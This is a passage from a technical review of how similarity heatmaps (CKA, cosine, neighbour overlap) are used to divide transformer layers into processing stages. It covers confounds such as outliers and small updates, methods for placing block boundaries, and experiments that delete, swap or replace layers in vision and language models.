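If layer X in the four-input example stands for the raw inputs, the best multiple of its matrix to subtract from layer Y's is 20/8 = 2.5. In the adjusted matrix, the diagonal cells for A and B are 1.5 and those for C and D are −1.5. Y separates A from B more than the inputs alone would predict and separates C from D less. The adjusted values measure these departures from the inputs. They no longer describe an arrangement of points, because each diagonal cell would then be the dot product of a vector with itself, which cannot be negative.

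The method discards any structure that a layer keeps from the input, including structure that the network uses. In a transformer, $K_0$ could come from the word embeddings. Subtracting it would remove part of the similarity that skip connections carry forward from the embeddings, but not similarity caused by a vector that layer 5 adds and that remains in all later layers. It would also leave an outlier that forms inside the network, since the embeddings do not contain it.

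### Rescaling features or tokens

Standardizing every feature, which Timkey and van Schijndel recommended for cosine similarity, also works well against massive activations in CKA. Suppose one token among 512 has huge values in 3 of 4,096 features. After standardization, each of those values is at most about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, the limit for any value in a sample of 512. The token's squared length is then about 5,600, compared with about 4,100 for an ordinary token, so it no longer dominates CKA.

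Standardizing each feature removes the weighting by variance that Kornblith and colleagues chose deliberately, so a feature that carries only noise counts as much as any other. The score also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating a layer before standardizing it gives a different result. Standardizing doesn't remove a dominant direction that is spread evenly over all the features, and neither does dropping only a few extreme features.

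Normalizing each token's vector to length 1 removes the extra weight of tokens with extreme norms, but it also discards any information in the norms. The number of such tokens still affects CKA, as it did with the cosine kernel on image networks. For example, if the first token of every text points in the same direction and ordinary tokens spread over 100 directions that are unrelated between layers, CKA is 0.02 for texts of 64 tokens and 0.28 for texts of 16.

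Seemingly minor preprocessing choices can reverse a result. Shi, Han and colleagues measured how the CKA between BLOOMZ language models and vision models changes with the size of the language model, using a middle layer and subtracting the average score on shuffled data. The correlation between size and CKA was 0.70 when they clipped extreme values before normalizing and −1.00 when they only normalized.

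### Comparing neighbours

Neighbour overlap does not use large distances. It is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its $k$ nearest in the other, averaged over inputs. The chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any layer width, or about 0.02 for 10 neighbours among 512 tokens. An outlier counts no more than any other token, so two layers that share only an outlier have an overlap of about 0.02, while their CKA is nearly 1. If only one layer has the outlier and the rest of the arrangement is identical, the overlap is close to 1 and CKA is about 0.02.

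The measure ignores the distances between inputs, so it cannot detect that two clusters have moved apart. Its value also depends on the sample size. Shi, Han and colleagues found that, with $k$ fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sample grew from 256 to 16,384 images. In a larger sample, an image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the comparison becomes finer. The overlap was much more stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the sample.

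Some hybrid measures use dot products only between neighbours. CKNNA, for example, applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both layers. This excludes long-range geometry but not necessarily outliers, because first tokens from different texts are neighbours of one another and have very large dot products unless the vectors are normalized first.

Other measures link neighbouring inputs into a graph to follow a curved surface (a manifold) on which the data may lie. The minimum spanning tree, for example, is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In comparisons of vision and language models, the overlap between two trees mostly reflected the overlap of single nearest neighbours rather than global shape, since about 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

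None of these measures corrects for small updates, because two states that differ only by a small update really are alike.

### A benchmark without a winner

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on image, text and graph networks. No measure was best across all of them, so the choice of measure has to depend on the suspected confound. Five of the tests compare different networks, for instance by checking whether a measure can separate models trained on true labels from models trained on random ones. The sixth, which is closest to a heatmap, checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get further apart. A measure does well on this test by producing a clean diagonal band, so success is weak evidence that it would find a real stage.

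| Confound | Correction | What the correction leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | Debiased HSIC, or a shuffled baseline | Groups of dominant inputs; small updates |
| Only some features recorded | The estimator of Chun and colleagues | Groups of dominant inputs; small updates |
| Picking the best of many layer pairs | Repeating the selection in every shuffle | Differences in effective dimension between layers |
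| Similarity already present in the inputs | Regressing out the input similarities | Outliers and directions that form inside the network |
| Outlier dimensions | Standardizing or dropping features | Dominant directions spread over many features |
| Tokens with extreme norms | Normalizing each token's vector | Large groups of tokens that point the same way |
| Dominant images or tokens | Leaving them out, or comparing neighbours | Small updates |
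| Small updates relative to the residual stream | No similarity measure; a null model based on norms gives a reference | What the layers compute |

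## Stages read from the heatmaps of current transformers

Several recent papers use similarity heatmaps to divide transformers into processing stages. Outliers, small updates and small samples can each produce such a division, so the value of these results depends on which of these causes the researchers ruled out. It also depends on how they placed the boundaries, because some methods return boundaries for any heatmap.

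### Divisions into three or four stages

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases in the CKA heatmaps of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, RoBERTa and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model: feature extraction, compression and specialization. It makes one of the strongest claims about such phases, that the drops in CKA between them confirm "fundamentally different computational operations".

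Fu and colleagues also use evidence from outside the heatmap. For each layer, they fitted the linear map that best turns the layer's input states into its output states, and counted the directions that this map carries with more than negligible strength. In GPT-2, which has 768 features, the count is between 683 and 740 in layers 0 to 2, drops to 323 at layer 3 and then climbs steadily to 756 at layer 11. The drop supports an edge between layers 2 and 3, but the counts show no second edge where compression would end and specialization begin. Fu and colleagues also give GPT-2's layers finer labels, such as "syntax analysis" for layers 3 and 4, but they took these from earlier studies of BERT, not from their own measurements.

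*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) compares each layer with the next in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It reports a "universal" structure of encoding, elaboration and output preparation. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.35 to 0.55 during encoding, 0.70 to 0.85 during elaboration and 0.60 to 0.70 during output preparation.

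Qwen3.6-27B, the model from the opening example, has the most detailed division: an encoder (layers 0 to 18), a reasoning module (19 to 49), a decoder (50 to 62) and layer 63 by itself. Layer 63 is labelled "unembedding", which normally means the step that turns the final state into scores for possible next tokens, but it is the last of the model's 64 ordinary layers. The division comes from the heatmap for maths problems, which is nearly identical to the one for philosophy questions.

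### How researchers place the boundaries

One method looks for jumps between neighbouring rows of the heatmap. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, score the boundary between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ as

$$\delta_\ell = \lVert M_{\ell+1,:} - M_{\ell,:}\rVert ,$$

where $M_{\ell,:}$ is row $\ell$ of the heatmap, the list of CKA scores between layer $\ell$ and every layer. A large $\delta_\ell$ means that two neighbouring layers relate differently to the rest of the network. This method can find no boundary at all, which is an advantage, but someone has to decide how high a peak must be to count.

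Hierarchical clustering starts with every layer in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. For Qwen3.6-27B, the distance between two layers was $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$, and the distance between two groups was the distance between their least similar layers, one from each group. The joins form a tree, and the number of groups depends on where one cuts it. The cut used for this model gave six groups, three of which make up the encoder in the published division.

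Clusters of this kind can contain non-consecutive layers. Layer 58 joined layer 63 instead of its neighbours, at a distance of about 1.05, which corresponds to a CKA of only 0.45. The published division still counts layer 58 as part of the decoder.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, made heatmaps of the cosine similarity between layers in vision transformers. They then searched for the best split into $k$ segments, each required to be a run of consecutive layers, with high similarity inside segments and low similarity between them. They treated this as a max-cut problem, which divides the nodes of a graph into groups so that the links between groups have the greatest total weight. They solved it by dynamic programming, which builds the best division of many layers from the best divisions of fewer.

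In a simple version, let $w(a,b)$ be the sum of one minus the similarity over all pairs of layers from $a$ to $b$. Let $C(m,b)$ be the lowest total of these sums when layers 1 to $b$ form $m$ blocks. Then $C(1,b) = w(1,b)$, and

$$C(m,b) = \min_{a<b}\,\big[\,C(m-1,a) + w(a+1,b)\,\big].$$

The last block runs from $a+1$ to $b$, and the formula minimizes over all its possible starting points. The total dissimilarity over all pairs is fixed, so minimizing the dissimilarity within blocks maximizes it between them. The user has to choose $k$, because the lowest total always falls as $k$ grows and reaches zero when every layer is its own block. Jacobs and colleagues show the same vision transformer divided into two blocks and into three.

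### Cutting a smooth band

Suppose a network has twelve layers, and similarity falls by 0.05 with every layer of distance. Neighbours score 0.95, and the first and last layers score 0.45. The heatmap is a smooth diagonal band with no edges. The dissimilarities between all pairs of layers in a block of $n$ layers add up to $0.05\,(n^3-n)/6$. This total grows roughly with the cube of $n$, so the division with the least dissimilarity inside its blocks has blocks of equal length.

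| Blocks requested | Cuts after layers | Average similarity within blocks | Average similarity between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 4 and 8 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 3, 6 and 9 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Average similarity is 0.18 higher within blocks than between them for every number of blocks tried, so the averages look like evidence for blocks but do not favour any particular number. Yet in the three-block division, layers 4 and 5 are in different blocks and score 0.95, which is higher than the 0.85 for layers 1 and 4 in the same block. All eleven jumps between neighbouring rows of the heatmap are the same size, 0.17, so the method of Goel and colleagues would correctly find no peak.

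A first check is whether neighbouring layers are less similar at the cuts than elsewhere. The masked-token model from the first section passes easily, because its CKA drops sharply between two neighbouring layers. A second check is to request one more block and see which cuts stay in place. A real edge should normally stay, but in the example the cut after layer 6 disappears when the number of blocks rises from two to three and returns when it rises to four.

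A stricter test compares the real map with a reference map that has no edges. The reference replaces each cell with the average of all cells at the same distance from the diagonal, which keeps only the overall decline with distance. If the algorithm finds equally good blocks in the reference, its cuts in the real map are not evidence of stages. Because the algorithm picks the best of many possible cuts, the test should also account for sampling noise by adding realistic noise to many copies of the reference and rerunning the algorithm on each.

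Finding the same cuts on new inputs doesn't establish that the blocks are real stages, because a smooth band with slight bumps would reproduce its bumps, and the cuts would follow them. Even a cut that passes all these tests shows only that the states change faster there, possibly because the updates to the residual stream are larger. Jacobs and colleagues therefore compared their partitions with random ones by training recurrent replacements for the blocks.

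### The controls in each study

The table compares the three divisions with two other recent analyses of language models.

| Study | Score | Inputs | First token of the text | Boundaries | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | CKA with an RBF kernel | Tokens from 2,000 texts of up to 512 tokens | Included, after normalization | Read from the heatmap | No |
| Pandey and colleagues | Cosine between neighbouring layers | 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, averaged over tokens | Included | Set at one quarter and three quarters of the depth | Yes |
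| Qwen3.6-27B heatmaps | Linear CKA | Tokens from 100 answers per task, with one map per answer | Outside the sample | Six clusters, grouped into four stages | No |
| *Beyond Adjacent Layers* | Linear CKA and cosine | 512 texts of 128 tokens, averaged over tokens | Included | Phases read from the heatmap, groups from spectral clustering | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Linear CKA | 200 conversations, averaged into 32 rows | No separate treatment | Jumps between rows | No |

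All four CKA analyses use the ordinary estimator, without debiasing or a shuffled baseline.

Pandey and colleagues place their boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the number of layers, rounded down, which means after layers 3 and 9 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 in Qwen2.5. The paper describes no procedure that found these positions in the data. It presents their consistency across architectures as a result, but using the same formula for every model guarantees that consistency. The paper also reports a sharp drop in similarity at 20% to 45% of the depth, mostly inside the elaboration phase, where similarity is supposed to be stable.

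Two of the controls that Pandey and colleagues ran have little bearing on whether the phases are real. Shuffling the layers destroys any pattern that depends on neighbouring layers being alike, including a smooth band without distinct phases. Repeating the visualizations with other projection methods cannot affect the cosines, because they were computed from the full vectors.

In randomly initialized networks, the cosine between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 at every layer, so the lower and uneven values in the trained models do come from training. However, changes in update size alone could produce the whole profile, without different kinds of computation. If updates are at right angles to the residual stream, a cosine of 0.92 means that each update is 43% as long as the stream. Under the same assumption, the values for GPT-2 correspond to updates of 1.5 to 2.7 times the stream's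 length in the first phase, 0.6 to 1.0 times in the second and 1.0 to 1.3 times in the third.

The paper's numbers need replication. The first token makes up between a fifteenth and a fifth of each average, and in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 it normally has an extreme norm and a nearly constant direction through the middle layers. Averages that include it should therefore have cosines close to 1 in those layers, well above the reported 0.70 to 0.85. According to the caption of another figure, on ambiguous words, one of its ratios also comes from "mock data".

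Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, measured the average CKA between layers of a small vision transformer throughout training on 1,000 images and found that it fell quickly at first and then settled. Together with the results from random networks, this suggests that transformers start out with very similar layers and that training makes some of them different. For such models, the dark parts of a heatmap may need explaining more than the bright ones. Other training choices also matter, since Jacobs and colleagues found that layers became more alike when training randomly skipped layers more often.

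The Qwen3.6-27B heatmaps use only tokens from the model's answers, which avoids the common problem of the first token of the prompt dominating the map. A newline or full stop in an answer could still dominate it if that token has an extreme norm. Each map also comes from a small sample, which inflates the similarity scores. For a 200-token answer, two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 50 would score 0.25 on average, and averaging the maps of 100 answers reduces noise but not this bias. Both maps also have an anomalous stripe at about layer 18, right beside the boundary between layers 18 and 19 where the reasoning module starts, so the clustering may have placed the boundary there because of one unusual layer instead of a lasting change.

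The first token is unlikely to cause the phases in *CAST*. Fu and colleagues excluded texts with fewer than 100 tokens, so first tokens make up at most 1% of the sample. They also recorded states after layer normalization, which gives all tokens vectors of similar length, so first tokens have little extra weight. Small updates could still explain the phases if the recorded states are the normalized inputs to each layer, since these come from the running sum. Fu and colleagues resampled their texts 20 times to estimate uncertainty in measures of the fitted linear maps, but not in the phase boundaries.

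Goel and colleagues used the smallest sample. They dropped tokens after which the model was confident about the next token, split the rest into blocks of 32, and averaged the blocks position by position. This left only 32 rows per layer, each an average over many tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting heatmap was almost uniform except for the first and last layers. A first token with an extremely large norm would produce the same pattern if it passed the filter, because it would always fall into the first row. In Llama 3 8B, the first token has such a norm in nearly every layer.

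### Measures that disagree about the same model

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* proposes compressing language models by grouping similar layers and keeping one from each group. It forms the groups by spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those similarities. The method uses cosine similarity by default, but it switched to CKA on four of the thirteen models because the cosine groups were too uneven.

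| Model | Layers | Share of layers in the largest group, cosine | Share of layers in the largest group, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 58% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 50% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 46% | 27% |

A reader of the cosine map would see one stage covering half of Qwen3-4B, while a reader of the CKA map would see several smaller ones. Goel and colleagues also found several compartments when they used CKA on an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. In the other nine models, the largest cosine group had at most 22% of the layers.

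An extreme first token could explain the difference. It raises the cosines between averages, but centering removes its effect from CKA here because all the texts had the same length. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B also have extreme first tokens, and their cosine groups were balanced, so the first token cannot be the whole explanation.

Averaging over tokens also affects the groups. In Mistral-7B, 5% of the positions held 68% of the variance across positions, compared with 14% to 16% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* attributes this to Mistral's attention, which it describes as limited to nearby tokens, but a few tokens with extreme activations would also concentrate the variance. When the method used CKA on all tokens instead of cosine similarity on token averages, the compressed Mistral predicted text better and the other two models predicted it worse. This comparison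 changes both the measure and the pooling, so it does not show which was responsible.

The groups also fit poorly with the three phases that the same paper describes. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 and 25 to 27 form a single group. The paper applied the model's final readout directly to each layer's state to test how ready it was for output, and the accuracy of next-token predictions within this group ranged from 2% to 78%. The layers in the group have similar states by the chosen measure, but they are clearly at different points in the computation. The group's exact extent is also uncertain, because another passage in the paper includes layers 19 to 27 in it.

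In some of these heatmaps, most pairs of layers are so similar that there is little room for distinct stages. In SmolLM3-3B, 590 of the 630 pairs have a CKA of at least 0.8, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 407 of 496 do. The paper's main statistic is that 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent pairs reach this threshold, but there are far more non-adjacent pairs in total. Qwen3-4B, which has the lowest ratio, has 114 non-adjacent pairs above the threshold. If similarity fell smoothly with distance, a model of that depth would have 99 if layers up to four apart passed and 130 if layers up to five apart did. However, three of Qwen3-4B's 35 adjacent pairs score below 0.8, which would not happen if the decline were perfectly smooth, so the model probably has some real drops in similarity.

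Two results in *CAST* also conflict. The compression phase is named for the drop in the number of directions in GPT-2's middle layers, but when Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis in a space that approximates the RBF kernel, the number stayed high throughout the network. Their CKA heatmap, which shows a "compression" block, also uses an RBF kernel, the kind of measurement in which the compression largely disappears.

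Different measures sometimes agree. Kapil and Upla used both linear CKA and a version of CCA that first discards the smallest components. In their vision transformer, similarity between neighbours was lowest at layers 4 and 5 on both measures, and similarity was high from there to the end. CCA gives equal weight to the components it keeps, so a single dominant direction is a less likely cause of this edge. The edge could still come from a change in the size of the updates.

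### Agreement across tasks and datasets

The correlation above 0.97 between the two Qwen3.6-27B heatmaps shows that the pattern is not a chance feature of 100 particular answers. It is weaker evidence for the block boundaries, because most transformer heatmaps are brighter near the diagonal, and this alone makes them correlate. For example, if similarity in a 64-layer network falls smoothly by 3% per layer in one heatmap and by 5% per layer in another, their off-diagonal cells correlate at 0.99, even though neither heatmap has any blocks.

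A fixed outlier would also make the heatmaps agree across tasks. Massive activations arise from the model's weights, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found similar profiles for maths, code and ordinary prose. A block caused by these activations, or by relative update sizes that depend mainly on the layer, would have the same edges whatever the task. The stripes in the Qwen maps appear at the same layers for both tasks, and the accompanying analysis attributes them to the architecture, probably to attention sinks, rather than to task-specific computation. Stability across tasks is therefore no reason to interpret the bright square as reasoning.

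*Beyond Adjacent Layers* grouped the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B using web text, Wikipedia, computer code and mathematical papers. The groups from the other three sources closely matched those from web text, with an adjusted Rand index of at least 0.84 (1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement). At most two of the retained layers changed. The paper concludes that the groups reflect the geometry of the residual stream and not peculiarities of the data. This is reasonable, but an extreme first token is part of that geometry and occurs in all four kinds of text.

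Finer features can depend strongly on the inputs even when the overall pattern is stable. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six base models with versions trained to reason. They computed CKA between activations recorded at 11 places in every layer, then summarized the heatmap by giving places with similar rows similar coordinates. They looked for the run of layers whose coordinates differed most between the base and reasoning models.

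Reasoning training hardly changed the overall profile of coordinates, but the run of layers that changed most varied with the maths problems used to find it. Runs found with 87 easier problems overlapped those found with AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, in only two of the six model pairs, and overlapped those found with AIME 2025 in none. A very high correlation between two whole heatmaps can hide differences in the few layers that matter most for a claim about reasoning.

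A stricter comparison for Qwen3.6-27B would use inputs that require no reasoning, such as random sequences of words. Maths and philosophy questions both require reasoning, so a block that appears for both could reflect reasoning or something the model does with any text. If the square from layer 19 to layer 49 also appeared for random words, the heatmap would not support the label "reasoning module".

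## Tests that change or replace the layers inside a block

A heatmap compares the states that layers produce, but a claim about stages is about what the layers do to those states. If each layer changes the state only slightly, neighbouring states will be similar even when the layers compute different things. Conversely, if a network repeatedly applies a layer that rotates every vector by 90 degrees, neighbouring states will have a cosine similarity of 0 even though every step is the same.

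Comparing two layers as functions requires giving them the same input, or putting one in the other's place and checking whether the network still works. The result we should expect depends on what the layers in the block do.

| Layers in the block | Delete one | Replace one with a layer from the same block | Replace one with a layer from another block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do almost nothing | Little harm | Little harm | Harm, if the new layer writes something unwanted |
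| Repeat one operation | Some harm | Little harm | Harm |
| Do different things | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Idle layers and layers that repeat one operation differ only in the deletion column, so a replacement test without a deletion test cannot distinguish a stage from a run of layers that the network barely uses.

### Probes and deletions in the image networks of 2020

In their first paper on blocks, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer of several ResNets. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the image's class from weighted sums of one layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside the block in networks that had one. The researchers also placed probes before and after each residual addition and found that the skip connections were important for preserving the representation inside the block.

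Layers with a flat probe curve may still do useful work, because a probe detects only what a linear classifier can read, and a layer might prepare something that becomes readable later. Deleting layers tests this. These ResNets have three sections that work at different image resolutions, and Nguyen and colleagues removed residual units one at a time from the end of each section. They kept the skip connections, so the state passed through each gap unchanged. In networks with a block, deletions from the middle section had little effect on test accuracy, unlike in networks without one. Across random seeds, the loss of accuracy seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

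The block's position therefore predicts which layers the network can do without. This prediction concerns function, but it suggests that the layers are idle rather than a processing stage, because removing a stage would do little harm only if the stage contributed little. Nguyen and colleagues likewise suggest that blocks indicate redundant modules, although their ReLU measurements showed that the layers are not inactive. Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a deletion when a block depends on a few dominant images. If 1% of the test images are dominant, a deletion that affected only those images would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the network then misclassified all of them.

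### A student that repeats a few shared layers

Jacobs and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of whether blocks in vision transformers correspond to shared computation. Their block-recurrent hypothesis states that a trained vision transformer can be rewritten with a few distinct layers, each applied several times in a row. For the state $h^{(\ell)}$ at depth $\ell$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}(x) - \big(B_k^{\,n_k}\circ\cdots\circ B_1^{\,n_1}\big)(x)\big\rVert_F \le \varepsilon, \qquad n_1+\dots+n_k=\ell .$$

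Here $B_1^{\,n_1}$ means that the shared layer $B_1$ runs $n_1$ times, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The condition applies at every depth, so the rewritten network must pass through the same intermediate states as the original and cannot do all the computation in one layer and leave the state unchanged after that. It also takes as many steps as the original, so it saves weights but not computing time.

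Jacobs and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training student networks, called Raptors, to imitate DINOv2 ViT-B, a 12-layer image encoder. They chose which layers each shared layer would replace by applying the contiguous-segment algorithm from the previous section to cosine similarities from 10,000 ImageNet images.

| Shared layers | Layers of DINOv2 that each one replaces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 |
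| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 |

The cut after layer 7 appears in all three divisions, and the cut after layer 10 remains when the number of blocks rises from three to four. The divisions therefore pass the check that existing cuts remain when one more block is requested.

A network that takes its own output as input is difficult to train because small errors accumulate. A three-layer student trained only to predict each state from DINOv2's correct previous state reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Jacobs and colleagues therefore started with a mixture of correct states and the student's own predictions, then gradually removed the correct states, which raised accuracy to 72.7%. They first trained each shared layer separately on its own segment, and later training all three together added another 5.7 points.

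The finished students were frozen and evaluated with simple readouts trained for three tasks. The depth score is the error in estimated distances, so lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet classification (%) | ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 shared layers | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| 3 shared layers | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| 4 shared layers | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
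| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, a smaller model | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

A student model with two shared layers keeps 96% of DINOv2's classification accuracy, and one with three keeps 98%. On segmentation, which labels every part of the image, these students keep 83% and 91% of its performance, and even a student with four shared layers does worse than the smaller DINOv2 model. The students reproduce the overall content of an image better than its spatial detail.

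The operation of the shared layers also varies with depth, because a small extra network gives each layer its current depth and rescales the outputs of its sublayers and of the whole layer. Adding this depth signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% in the tests of individual training choices. The result supports repetition with an adjustment for depth somewhat more than strict repetition.

A student's success shows that one flexible layer can learn to approximate the sequence of states that seven layers of DINOv2 produce, but those seven layers may still compute quite different functions. Jacobs and colleagues also found that students reconstructed the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. An untrained network cannot have learned any stages, so good reconstruction alone is not evidence of learned stages. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the structure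 comes partly from the residual architecture and partly from training.

### Random cuts and exchanged layers

If the edges of a block matter, a student model divided at those edges should do better than one divided elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues tested this with a different vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 to an accuracy of 90.7%. For two, three and four shared layers, they compared the algorithm's division with ten random divisions into consecutive segments and ten that scattered each shared layer over non-consecutive depths. The algorithm's division gave accuracy "often greater than one standard deviation above" that of random divisions.

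That advantage is modest. If the results of random divisions followed a bell curve, about one in six would be at least one standard deviation above the average. Some random divisions are also very lopsided. A 12-layer network can be cut in two in only 11 places, and the most uneven cuts require one shared layer to imitate eleven layers. Beating a division into equal parts would be harder and would give better evidence that the heatmap's edges are in the right place. Jacobs and colleagues compared against random divisions on CIFAR-100 but not on DINOv2, so the 96% and 98% figures do not test the edges.

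Exchanging layers within the original network is a more direct test because it uses the network's own layers. Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 with other layers from the same network and measured ImageNet accuracy. Replacements from the same block preserved accuracy, while those from a different block made it collapse. Of their results, this one links block membership to function most directly.

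The distance between layers could explain part of the contrast, however. In the division into three blocks, two layers from the same block are on average 2.4 layers apart, while two from different blocks are 5.5 apart. Even if a network's layers changed smoothly with depth, replacing a layer with a distant one would do more harm than replacing it with a nearby one. Jacobs and colleagues do not describe matching the replacements for distance. A fairer test would replace layer 7 with layer 6 and then with layer 8, because both are one layer away but only layer 8 is in a different block.

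The size of the updates is another possible cause. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, measured norms in several vision transformers and found that late layers of DINOv2 add vectors with larger norms than the stream itself. The norm of the stream also grows with depth, so a late layer moved to an early position could outweigh the stream whatever it computes. Rescaling the layer's output to the size of the update it replaces would control for this. Deleting each layer as well as replacing it would show whether the layers within a block share an operation or are dispensable.

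Jacobs and colleagues did not remove extreme tokens or outlier dimensions, although parts of their design reduce the risk. They computed cosines token by token, so a long vector has no extra weight. The DINOv2 teacher also has register tokens, extra tokens that other researchers introduced to keep image patches from developing extreme norms. An outlier dimension shared by all tokens could still raise the cosines and move the cuts. It could not by itself give a student 83% accuracy, so the omission affects the location of the cuts more than the finding that a few shared layers suffice.

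They also report that in a larger DINOv2 model, the angle through which tokens turn at each layer changes abruptly at the block boundaries. The angle is calculated from the cosine between neighbouring states, which the heatmap already shows next to its diagonal, so the abrupt change is not independent support.

### Training with randomly skipped layers

Jacobs and colleagues also changed the heatmap through training. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips each layer at random with a fixed probability, and varied that probability between models. They then trained student networks with three shared layers to imitate the transformers. As the probability rose, the transformers' layers became more similar to one another, the students reconstructed the transformers' states more accurately, and classification accuracy improved in both. The researchers excluded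 models trained at probabilities of 0.7 and above because training behaved abnormally.

Across the remaining models, higher similarity between layers was associated with better reconstruction. The reconstruction score is computed after rescaling and shifting each of the student's token vectors to fit the teacher's, so it doesn't measure errors in the vectors' norms.

This experiment shows that a training method can make layers both more alike and easier to replace with repeated ones. But training a network with layers missing also encourages each layer to be dispensable, and dispensable layers would also produce a bright heatmap and be easy to imitate. The association is therefore as consistent with redundancy as with a shared operation. It also concerns the heatmap's overall brightness, so it cannot show whether the block edges are in the right places.

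### One new layer in place of a block

Tomar and colleagues argue that recurrence is too specific an interpretation. If a block carries out one simple transformation in many small steps, a single layer might do it in one step. Their method, published in September 2026, divides the network into as few segments as possible while keeping the first and last states of each segment similar. It then replaces each segment with a single layer. To initialize that layer, it tries each of the segment's own layers and an average of their weights, and keeps the one whose output is closest to the segment's final state. The shortened network is then trained to match the original at the end of every segment.

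The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for three 12-layer encoders. The Raptor reuses six layers over 12 steps, while the other two shortened networks run six layers once each. WDPruning is an existing method that shortens networks without identifying blocks.

| Encoder | Original | Raptor | One new layer per block | WDPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
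| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 |

In classification, running a new layer once does about as well as repeating a shared one, so classification does not need the repeated steps. This weakens the case for recurrence but not the case for the block as a unit, because one layer can reproduce each block's mapping from input to output. Segmentation scores again drop more. DINOv2 fell from 47.3 to 44.2 with the Raptor and to 42.9 with one layer per block, and DINOv3 fell from 54.9 to 49.1 and 47.4, respectively. At least some of the intermediate steps therefore contribute spatial detail.

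The comparison with WDPruning gives only weak support for the block edges. The block-based method leads by 0.1 to 0.7 points with six layers and by at most 0.1 with five. Its lead is much larger on some microscope images. When detecting cancer in slides from a dataset not used to train the readout, the Hibou-B encoder scored 90.5% with all 12 layers, 96.2% with four block-based layers and 74.0% with four WDPruning layers. The two methods also differ in how they initialize and train the shortened network, so the gap can't be attributed to the edges alone, although Tomar and colleagues say that finding better blocks improves performance. Moving the cuts by a layer or two while keeping the method the same would isolate the effect of the edges.

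Tomar and colleagues call a block "functionally redundant" when its layers "implement highly similar transformations", but their formula gives each layer its usual input and compares the outputs. Those outputs are the network's successive states, so the formula measures the similarity of the states rather than of the transformations. They also attribute blocks to small updates, but this fits poorly with the late layers of DINOv2, where they found updates longer than the stream. Such updates can leave the cosine high only if they point mostly along the stream, so their direction must matter more than their size in those layers.

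### Looping part of an image encoder

Ye and colleagues used a CKA block to choose which layers of an image encoder to loop, and also tried other windows. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they identified CKA blocks at layers 0–14, 15–16 and 17–30, with layer 31 on its own. They then trained four versions of the model, each looping a different window of 14 layers, and averaged each version's scores on three tests of visual understanding.

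| Looped layers | Position relative to the blocks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | Exactly one block | 68.5 |
| 3–16 | Crosses the edge after layer 14 | 67.8 |
| 0–13 | Inside the first block | 67.2 |
| 14–27 | Crosses the edges after layers 14 and 16 | 63.2 |

A version without the loop scored 64.1. Ye and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the best and worst windows, which fits the idea that a loop should repeat one coherent operation. But the window from layer 3 to layer 16 also crosses an edge, and it did slightly better than the window entirely inside the first block. The evidence against crossing edges therefore comes from a single window. The edge after layer 16 may matter more than the one after layer 14, but testing this would take more windows.

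### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

In 2024, Lad and colleagues found that language models keep working when a single layer is skipped or two neighbouring layers are swapped, except near the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but its performance on maths suffered. Csordás and colleagues cite both results as reasons to doubt that models use all their depth.

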